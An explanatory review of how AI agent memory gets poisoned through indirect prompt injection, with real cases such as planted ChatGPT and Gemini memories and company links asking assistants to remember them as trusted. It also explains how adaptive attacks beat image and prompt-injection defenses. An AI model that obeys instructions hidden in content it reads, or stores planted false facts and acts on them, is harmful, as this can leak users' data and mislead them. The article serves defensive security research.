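# Evaluating agent memory defenses against attackers who know the defense

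## What is agent memory, how is it poisoned, and what defends it?

Agent memory is information that an AI agent stores in one session and brings back into its context in later ones. An AI agent is a program that runs on a large language model and can use tools to read mail, search the web, run code or send messages for its user. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so anything that should carry over, such as a user's dietary restrictions or the state of a half-finished project, must be stored outside it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have a memory store of this kind.

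Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content into that store to influence what the agent does later. Researchers have published many such attacks and a growing number of defenses. It is hard to judge whether a defense works, because an attacker who learns how it operates can change the attack to get around it.

### The memory pipeline

For example, Maria tells her email assistant on Monday that she likes short replies and wants meetings before noon. The assistant saves a note of this in a memory store. On Thursday, she asks it to reply to a colleague. The software retrieves the note and places it in the model's context, so the assistant sends a two-line reply proposing a meeting at ten o'clock.

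*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) puts the first three steps into notation. It defines a memory system as a tuple (S, W, R), where S is the persistent store, W is the function that turns the current context into a change to S, and R is the function that takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries. In current agents, R typically returns entries without checking where they came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds two phases, sharing memories between agents and forgetting them or rolling them back, which start to matter when someone has to clean up after poisoning.

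Writing is messier than Maria's example suggests. Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels:

- Someone explicitly tells the agent to remember something.
- The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant.
- The conversation outgrows the space available, or the session ends, and the agent condenses it into a summary that it keeps.
- The agent turns a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure.

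A request determines the content of the memory only in the first channel. In the other three, the model chooses what to keep while processing everything in its context, including other people's emails.

The memory backend, the mechanism that stores and retrieves memories, also varies. In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) built a simulated email assistant much like Maria's and ran it with four common backends.

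| Backend | What it keeps | What comes back later |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window context | The full conversation history, minus the oldest text once the window fills up | Whatever still fits |
| Retrieval over past conversations | Conversation text in chunks of 512 characters, each with an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) | The 8 chunks closest in meaning to the user's current message |
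| Explicit list | Notes that the agent saves through a memory tool | The whole list, at every turn |
| Extracted facts (the open-source system Mem0) | Facts that a second language model distills from each turn and reconciles with older ones | The 10 facts closest in meaning to the current message |

These differences affect both Maria and an attacker. She can read an explicit list and delete a line she doesn't recognize, but she usually can't read a store of embeddings. However, a bad entry on the list is recalled every time, while a bad chunk in an index is recalled only if it resembles what she is asking about. If the memory stores extracted facts, the planted text also has to survive a rewrite by the extraction model.

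### How outside content gets in

Attackers usually get in through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, rather than typing them in as the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. The attack can work because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates commands from material to read. The model may therefore follow a command that a stranger put in an email.

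The same paper contains an early demonstration of memory poisoning. Greshake and colleagues gave a GPT-4 chat application a simple memory store and exposed it to an injection that made it save part of the injected text. After they reset the application, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. Then the injected behavior, a pirate accent, came back.

Injection is a delivery route and poisoning is a result, and each can occur without the other. An injection that makes an assistant forward one email may leave nothing in memory. A user's own actions can also poison memory. Microsoft (2026) found companies putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages, with links that filled in the user's prompt and added a request to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, its researchers counted 50 distinct prompts of this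 kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. These were attempts, and how well they worked varied between assistants and over time.

Because memory persists, an attacker can plant an item in one session that takes effect in a later one. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, describes a planted item that resurfaces weeks later "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with" (quoted in O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). One planted item can also affect any number of sessions until somebody removes it. In experiments by Piet and colleagues, planted memories still took effect after 100 ordinary sessions.

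Detection is also harder because the email that carried the memory has left the context by the time the agent retrieves it, so a detector that scans incoming mail has nothing to scan. Many agents then place retrieved memories in the system prompt, the part of the context that developers train models to trust most. Tests also need to span multiple sessions. AgentDojo, a widely used prompt injection benchmark, runs each attack within a single session, and Dash and colleagues point out that such a test cannot show whether something planted in one session does damage in the next.

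Poison also comes in two kinds, instructions and false statements, and false statements are harder to screen for. A stranger might send Maria an email with a hidden instruction that her assistant should always recommend a certain caterer. A screening program can look for a command like that. The stranger might instead write that the office has moved its weekly meeting to Friday, when it hasn't. That email reads like dozens of true announcements in the same inbox, and only someone who knows the office calendar could tell it was false.

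How easily a bare false statement gets into memory depends heavily on the agent. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same language model. Fabricated facts ended up in memory in about 8% of cases on OpenClaw, which saves sparingly, and in about 65% on Hermes, which has a much looser rule about what to keep. Because both agents used the same model, the difference probably comes from their memory design.

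Deployed products have also had this problem. In September 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* that a web page could plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI closed the channel that leaked the data, but web pages could still write memories at that point. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, from February 2025, describes a document that caused Google's Gemini to save false facts. Google rated the risk low in both likelihood and impact.

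### Where defenses act

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which covers 274 papers, reports that most defensive work so far has addressed injection and comparatively little has addressed poisoning. *The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts memory defenses by whether they intervene when the agent writes to memory, when it reads from memory, or just before it acts. It also helps to ask whether each defense judges a memory by its content or by its origin.

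Content screening filters each entry before the assistant saves it. The filter may look for known attack patterns, ask a second language model to judge the text, or measure how far the entry's embedding lies from what the store normally holds. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a version that gives each entry a trust score between 0 and 1 and stores only those that score high enough. Screening is easy to add to an existing agent because it needs no record of where the text came from. Without that record, though, the filter can detect the false announcement about Friday only from its wording.

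Trust scoring at retrieval acts on the retrieved entries without changing the store. The same system lowers an entry's trust as it ages, on the reasoning that old information is more likely to be outdated or corrupted, and then ranks or drops entries by trust. The drawback is that Maria's preference for mornings loses trust at the same rate as a planted note. Other designs have the model answer separately from each retrieved passage and then combine the answers, so a single bad passage has to outweigh the good ones. This helps less when only one memory is relevant to the question.

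A provenance gate uses the record of where a memory came from and what it was derived from to decide whether the agent may store, retrieve or act on it. In the blunt version that Piet and colleagues implement, opening the inbox sets a flag that stops the assistant from saving anything more until the session ends. This keeps the stranger's email out of memory, however innocent it looks, but it also blocks the new client's phone number that Maria wanted to keep.

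*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes something more graded, in which a memory's trust is the minimum of a score for its origin and a score for its content:

trust = min(provenance, content)

For example, if emails from strangers score 0.2 for origin, a stranger's message stays at 0.2 even when its text is persuasive enough to score 0.9. The system also carries a memory's origin score over to any memory derived from it. The defense therefore depends on accurate origin records, which are difficult to maintain when an agent keeps summarizing material from mixed sources.

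The remaining approach assumes that some poison will get in and limits consequential actions, meaning those with outside effects, such as a payment, a sent message or a changed setting. Piet and colleagues do this with information-flow control, which labels data by trust, tracks the labels as the data moves and blocks the actions they forbid. In their assistant, a session becomes tainted if it reads the inbox or retrieves a memory with a tainted label. A tainted session passes its label on to whatever it saves and cannot send mail. Maria's assistant might still tell her that the meeting is on Friday, because the rule restricts outgoing messages and doesn't check whether answers are true. But it could not send her data to a stranger because of a planted memory. The drawback is that it can't read an email and then answer it unless she steps in.

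### How to tell whether a defense works

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, under a stated number of attempts. Papers differ on what the goal is. For Piet and colleagues, an attack succeeds when the attacker receives an email containing the user's private information. For Dash and colleagues it succeeds once the malicious content is in the store, and they report separately how often a stored item goes on to influence a later session. Their averages for undefended agents show how much this matters:

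| Agent | Malicious content stored (their ASR) | Later influence, where stored |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 66.67% | 64.70% |
| OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the products gives a success rate for the full attack chain of roughly 43% on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw. Hermes looks twice as vulnerable as OpenClaw by the first column, but about eight times as vulnerable by the full chain.

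ASR means little without utility, which is how well the agent still does its legitimate work with the defense in place, whether or not an attack is under way. Memory poisoning can't succeed against an assistant that remembers nothing, but that assistant also can't do tasks that need memory. Piet and colleagues divide utility into seven kinds of task, based on what each requires of memory, whether it involves reading the inbox and whether it involves sending anything. They report these separately because two defenses with the same average score can impair different tasks. For example, a ban on sending doesn't affect someone who only reads and files mail.

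A static attack set is a fixed collection of attacks assembled without regard to the defense under test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes reusing prompts that worked on an earlier model as common practice. This can make a defense look stronger than it is. For example, every promotional prompt that Microsoft collected contained wording such as "remember" or "in future conversations", so a filter that blocked those phrases would get a perfect score on the collection. That score would not measure how well the filter works against a company that has seen the list of phrases and words its request differently.

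An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. Running a well-known attack algorithm with its usual settings doesn't qualify, even if the algorithm is strong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) explains that people tuned those settings against older defenses, so they are likely to work poorly against a new one.

The assumption that the attacker knows the defense comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Under what is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key has to stay secret. The practical reason is that designs leak and are hard to replace, while keys are easy to change. Many real attackers will know less than the principle assumes (Dash and colleagues assume one who doesn't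 even know which model the agent runs on), but a defense that withstands an informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one, and the reverse does not hold.

Carlini and colleagues allow a machine-learning defense to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace the secret and an attacker who can query the system cannot work it out. A cryptographic key that signs the origin labels on Maria's memories could meet both conditions. A secret list of forbidden phrases would fail the second, because anyone can set up the same assistant, send it mail and look at what it saves.

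## Why did defenses against adversarial examples keep failing?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known examples are images. A classifier might correctly label a photo of a truck, then label it a frog after an attacker shifts the colors by amounts too small to notice. In 2013, groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy showed that neural networks have this weakness, and researchers have been proposing defenses ever since. Most of these defenses failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. This history matters for agent memory because the defenses' designers had usually run attacks, seen them fail and wrongly concluded that the defenses worked.

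### How an attack searches for errors

Researchers first fix how much the attacker may change. For a picture x with correct label y, a classifier f and a limit ε, the attacker needs a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The size of δ is usually measured as the largest change to any single color value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photos in ten categories, the usual limit is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the limit.

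Nobody can compute that share exactly for a large network. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, researchers instead run an attack and count the pictures the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on the true share, and a better attack may lower that bound.

Most attacks follow the gradient. Someone with full access to the network (a white-box attacker) can calculate, for every color value, whether raising or lowering it makes the classifier's answer worse. The attack moves all the values in the harmful direction, pulls the picture back inside the limit and repeats, often hundreds of times. One step of the standard method, projected gradient descent, looks like this:

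x_next = Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)))

Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the answer is; ∇L is its gradient; α is the step size; and Proj moves the picture back inside the limit. The search can fail either because the picture has no adversarial example within the limit or because the search missed one, and the measured accuracy is the same in both cases.

### Ten detectors

By 2017, attempts to make classifiers label altered pictures correctly had gone badly, and several groups tried to detect and reject such pictures instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained detector's parameters.

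Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about the defense, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general-purpose attack. One detector caught 99% of the pictures from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

None of the ten defenses withstood the attacker who knew everything. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One network had learned to put adversarial pictures of handwritten digits in a separate class, and it caught 98.5% of those made by an attacker unaware of the defense. An attacker who knew about the defense beat it every time, with changes about 10% larger on average.

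The detectors mostly relied on artifacts of particular attacks. One checked images of digits for unusual statistical components and found a real difference, which Carlini and Wagner traced to the border of the images. The border is almost always black in the originals and slightly gray after a typical attack, so an attacker who knows this can leave it unchanged. Another detector measured how typical a picture was in the network's internal representation, much as some memory filters measure how far an entry's embedding lies from the rest of the store. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial pictures scored as more typical than the originals.

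The detector that held up best switched off parts of the network at random and checked whether the answer stayed the same. It still caught 60% of the pictures in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They found that their formula for combining "fool the classifier" with "fool the detector" guided the search poorly. With a new formula, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked far stronger than it was. It did force the changes to CIFAR-10 pictures to be about five times larger, but the changes were still invisible.

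### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a common cause for many of these misleading results. They examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose papers all argued for robustness against white-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defense deprives the attacker of a usable gradient. This can happen in several ways:

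- The defense contains a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding.
- The defense makes random choices, so a gradient calculated for one choice is wrong for the next.
- The defense runs the picture through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or blows up.

In each case the gradient search fails to find adversarial examples, but they still exist. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly.

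For example, Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding, which replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They hoped to disrupt the nearly linear behavior that some researchers blamed for adversarial examples. But the encoding also turns a smooth scale into steps. Raising 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to choose a direction. A slightly larger change can still move the value to the next step and change the network's answer.

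Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary gradient attacks would not work on the encoding, so they built a special attack for it. On CIFAR-10 with the usual limit, the encoded network kept 50% accuracy under that attack. When they also trained the network on adversarial pictures, it kept 80%, which would have been remarkable.

Athalye and colleagues ran the network forward with the real encoding but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were smooth instead of stepped. This gradient is slightly wrong but points in a useful direction. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0% for the encoding alone, and from 80% to 30% for the version with extra training. In the same study, a network with the extra training and no encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack. This is probably because the network had trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a strong one.

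In Buckman and colleagues' own tests, an attack with full access to the defended network lowered its accuracy only to 80%, while adversarial pictures made on a different network lowered it to 67%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so something must have been wrong with the full-access attack.

Another of the nine defenses resized and padded each picture at random. Its designers thought an attack that covered many more of the random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of the choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

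### Warning signs

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist in the same 2019 guide that made the case for adaptive attacks. The checklist's most useful part is a set of comparisons whose correct results are known in advance. A stronger attack should never do worse than a weaker one, because an attacker with more information, time or freedom can do everything a weaker attacker can.

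| Comparison | What a sound test should find |
|---|---|
| Many small steps against a single step | Many steps succeed at least as often |
| Full access to the network against seeing only its outputs | Full access succeeds at least as often |
| A larger limit ε against a smaller one | Success never goes down |
| No limit on the change | Success reaches 100% |
| Gradient search against random changes | Random changes find almost nothing that the search missed |
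| Twice as many steps | Success hardly changes, so the search had finished |

Some accuracy results are impossible for any defense. If an attacker can change each color value by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, they can turn any picture into a plain gray square, and no classifier can do better than guessing. If a defense scores higher than that under such an attack, the attack used to test it is broken.

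In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to state the threat model, report accuracy on unaltered pictures, and release the code and trained model so that others can try their own attacks. They recommend counting a picture as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it, rather than averaging each attack separately, because a real attacker can use whichever one works. When a later study cuts a defense's accuracy from 99% to 80%, papers that compare against that defense should use 80%.

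A failed comparison is good evidence that the attack needs improvement, but passing every comparison is weak evidence that the defense works. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and its first item is a warning not to follow it mindlessly. They expected that useless defenses could satisfy every recommendation, and noted that some of the strongest known defenses didn't.

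### Thirteen defenses with better tests

The advice had an effect. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen defenses from recent leading conferences and got around all of them. (Three of the thirteen papers, by their own account, had no explicit adaptive analysis, so the improvement was not universal.)

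"Got around" means that accuracy fell well below the published figure, and it didn't always fall to zero. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Defense | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Several models trained to disagree in their errors (ε = 0.01) | 48% | 0% |
| Several models combined through an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
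| A layer that keeps only the strongest signals, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Mixing each picture with other pictures | about 57% | 44% |
| Deleting and reconstructing pixels, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| One adversarially trained detector per category | 55% | 37% |

Breaking the defense in the first row took no clever ideas. The original evaluation ran attacks for only ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack from different starting points brought it to 7%, and adding a different type of attack fully broke the defense. In the mixing defense, the underlying network had an accuracy of 42.5% without any mixing, so the defense had added almost nothing.

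The error-correcting code paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5. At that limit, an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, so accuracy should have fallen to the level of guessing. The paper nevertheless cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence that the defense's gradients were fine.

Tramèr and colleagues first thought the designers of the detectors in the last row had done everything right. In one version of that defense, an ordinary classifier picks a category, and that category's detector then accepts or rejects the picture. The designers' adaptive attack targeted whichever wrong category's detector was easiest to satisfy, even when the classifier had picked a different wrong category. The attack therefore used some of its limited changes on a detector that did not affect the result. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong category at a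 time, and accuracy for this version fell from 30% to 11%.

Many designers tested their work with attacks that had broken earlier defenses, without considering what the new defense required. Others wrote attack objectives too complicated for the search to make progress on. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own. They also warn against using their attacks as templates, because for any given attack someone can build a worthless defense that stops it.

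Other fields have repeated the mistake. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defenses meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. Researchers had built defenses that change the gradients these attacks depend on, but kept testing them with fixed attacks and settings.

### What standard attack suites can do

One remedy for designers tuning attacks badly is an attack that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could still test their defenses incorrectly. They built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a row. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest input change that fools the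 model, and one uses no gradients, so obfuscating them does not stop it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers without having to study the individual defenses. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack, applies the same test to every entry, so readers can compare defenses without relying on each designer's skill as an attacker.

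Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can be more than that. The two groups tested four of the same defenses. AutoAttack only partly broke two of them, while Tramèr and colleagues' hand-built attacks broke both completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to a defense that rejects suspicious inputs, because it searches for inputs that the model mislabels and doesn't try to evade a detector.

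RobustBench's entry rules reflect this problem. The leaderboard excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimization loop on each input. Croce and colleagues know of no standard test that works reliably on those designs. They also flag entries where AutoAttack's result looks doubtful and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. The standard suite is therefore most reliable for a family of similar, closely studied models, which usually doesn't include a new kind of defense.

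### What held up, and at what cost

Two of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018 withstood their attacks, and both were forms of adversarial training. One of them had promised little to begin with, about 15% accuracy at half the usual limit. The other was the standard method of Madry and colleagues, which trains the network on the worst pictures an attack can find:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

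The inner part represents the attacker, who looks for the most damaging change δ to each training picture. The outer part represents the defender, who adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the damage. Unlike thermometer encoding, this training leaves the gradient usable. Attacks on the trained network make progress and succeed on many pictures but not all, which is one reason to trust the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured.

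Later versions did better. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in 2021, which used extra training data, labeled 92.23% of unaltered pictures correctly and 66.58% under AutoAttack. The best entry without extra data reached 88.50% and 64.64%. Both were less accurate on unaltered pictures than the ordinary network that Athalye and colleagues trained in 2018, which reached 95%, and both still mislabeled about a third of the pictures under attack. A network trained against small shifts in every color value also gains only limited protection against other kinds of change.

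Certified defenses replace the attack with a proof. Randomized smoothing, the best-known method for large networks, makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and lets the classifier vote. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the picture can't overturn the vote. In its simplest form, the guarantee covers every change up to the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the winning label's share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R measures the total change as a straight-line distance. With σ = 0.25 and 90% of the vote, R is about 0.32. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, and shifting every one of them by 8/255 adds up to a distance of about 1.74. The guarantee in this example therefore covers changes about a fifth as large as those in the usual test. More noise widens the radius but makes the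 pictures harder to classify.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about smoothing in general. The guaranteed radius is typically smaller than changes that people can't see, and the repeated voting takes a lot of computation. The certificate also guarantees only that the label will stay the same, which helps little if the label was wrong to begin with. Still, a certificate is a lower bound on robustness that no future attack within its stated limits can undo, whereas adversarial training has only been shown to withstand the attacks that people have tried.

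### Where the comparison with memory breaks down

All these results depend on the limit ε, a crude stand-in for "a person would still see a truck". Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited, but it defines a set of allowed changes. Researchers can therefore talk about the worst case within that set, compare defenses on it, and sometimes prove something about it.

Agent memory has no such set. The stranger who tells Maria's assistant that the office meeting has moved to Friday can write any email at all, or send several, instead of making a tiny change to a true one. Malware is a closer comparison. Carlini and colleagues point out that a malicious program doesn't need to resemble an original, as long as it still does its harm and gets past the detector.

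Gradients are also a poorer guide when searching for an attack in text than in images, because a color value can change by a thousandth but a word can only be swapped for another word. The email may pass through a summary, a retrieval step that picks a few entries and a model that samples its wording at random before it causes harm. RobustBench would exclude a classifier with random choices or a selection step that leaves no gradient, and a memory system may well have both. A failed automated attack on such a system is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on an image classifier. Nasr and colleagues conclude that tests of language-model defenses should include human attackers, and they consider current testing of these defenses worse than image-defense testing was a decade ago.

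Some of the differences favor the defender. A white-box attacker on an image classifier sets every input value directly and can retry thousands of times in private. Someone who emails Maria controls one message among many and may never learn what the assistant saved. Some memory defenses also restrict what the agent may do with bad inputs rather than trying to recognize them. The rate at which image defenses failed is therefore a poor predictor of how memory defenses will do.

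## Did prompt-injection defenses repeat the failure?

Prompt injection defenses are a better guide to memory defenses than image defenses are, because they also face attackers who can write any text. So far, these defenses have largely repeated the failure. Their designers reported that few or no attacks got through. Other researchers then adapted the attacks, and most of the defenses they retested let through more than half of the adapted attacks.

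In the largest retest, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses. Most of the team work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Two members, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had earlier broken many of the image defenses.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Two of the twelve defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce something its developer forbids. The other ten address prompt injection.

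| Approach | Defenses | How they work | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Add text to the prompt that marks, repeats or reinforces what the model should follow | Above 95% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Have a separate detector screen what goes in or comes out | 71% for PIGuard, about 90% or more for the others |
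| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The designers of most of these defenses had reported success rates near zero.

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each one comes to the goal, selects the best and uses them to update the next proposals. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with four kinds of attacker:

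- Gradient methods use the model's internals to choose which words to swap. They are still unreliable on text, and the group used them against only one defense.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for high scores.
- Search keeps a pool of candidates and has a language model rewrite the promising ones, with up to 800 queries per test case.
- Human attackers work by trial and error. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

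These methods need different levels of access to the model: white-box access, queries that return the probabilities behind each answer, or queries that return only the answer. At all three levels, Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They also gave the reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of each defense's paper, which described how the defense worked.

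### What the static attacks missed

Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text and tells the model to focus on the trusted part. Nasr and colleagues tested four models on AgentDojo, with and without this defense, first using the benchmark's fixed attack and then using their search.

| Model | Static attack, no defense | Static attack, Spotlighting | Search, no defense | Search, Spotlighting |
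|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The 1% in the third row is weak evidence that Spotlighting works, because MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injection, and the static attack rarely worked on it even without Spotlighting. Under the search, Spotlighting made no real difference on the first three models.

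GPT-5 Mini is an exception, because Spotlighting seems to have helped with that model. The static attack could not have shown this because it never succeeded in the first place. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. Single runs of the search also vary a lot, so the drop from 75% to 47% may be partly luck.

Keeping MELON's design secret from the attacker gave some protection, but not much. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless substitute. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request can't be the reason, so the incoming text probably is. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker had no information about the defense, and in 95% when the attacker knew how MELON works.

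Among the filters, PIGuard held up best at 71%, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that an agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% with no defense to 39%.

As a group, human attackers did better than the search. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded on each. This comparison favors the humans, because many people worked on each combination and the search had a single run. Three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model, but contestants still produced 69 working attacks.

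Nasr and colleagues warn against using their attack success rates to rank the defenses. They followed each defense's original test procedure where they could, so "success" means different things. For StruQ, the attack had to make the model output a fixed phrase, while on AgentDojo it had to make the agent carry out a harmful action. They also chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defense. The attack success rates of 71% for PIGuard and 100% for StruQ therefore don't show that PIGuard is safer.

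They also left out defenses that plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks could not have succeeded in most of the test cases. (Such defenses enforce security outside the model, and Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that several report near-elimination of AgentDojo's attacks.)

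### How the original tests went wrong

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) examined how designers had tested their defenses. One of its main examples is SecAlign, the predecessor of MetaSecAlign. SecAlign's designers tested it mostly with a single injected instruction, which told the model to print one particular word. They reported a success rate of zero for a standard gradient attack.

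Jia and colleagues kept the standard attack but varied both the user's task and the attacker's. They scored the attack from 0 to 1 by how well the model performed the attacker's task. Against SecAlign, the attack scored 0.24 on one benchmark and 0.72 on another. When they also adapted it to SecAlign's way of separating instructions from data, the scores rose to 0.46 and 0.88. Much of the gap therefore appeared before they adapted the attack to the defense. These runs covered only 50 and 25 cases, so the figures are rough. They also adapted a handwritten attack, which did slightly worse than the original (0.04 against 0.06 on the first benchmark), so tailoring an attack to a defense doesn't guarantee a stronger one.

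SecAlign's reported utility had a similar problem. The SecAlign paper compared the defended and undefended models by how often a judge preferred their answers to those of an older model. The two scored about the same, but models that differ in ability can get similar scores when compared with a weak model. On tasks with known correct answers, Jia and colleagues measured a drop in utility from 0.65 without the defense to 0.48 with it.

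Jia and colleagues object to relying on AUC to evaluate detectors. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random clean one. A detector in use also needs a cutoff for flagging text, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee a good cutoff. Attention Tracker, which looks for signs that the model's attention has shifted to an injected instruction, had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on both benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks on one of them. It missed none on the other until they optimized the attack against it, after which it missed up to 96%.

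*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much adaptation adds to an attack that is already strong. It tested eight defenses on agents that use tools. One was a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as the gibberish that gradient attacks tend to produce. Another used a model to paraphrase incoming text and break up carefully tuned wording.

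| Defense | Agent's model | Gradient attack built without regard to the defense | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

The attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight defenses. Ordinary injections against the Llama agent succeeded only 9% of the time with no defense. The study used two small models and 100 test cases, and it gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defense. It tested each defense alone, so the results don't show how well several would work together.

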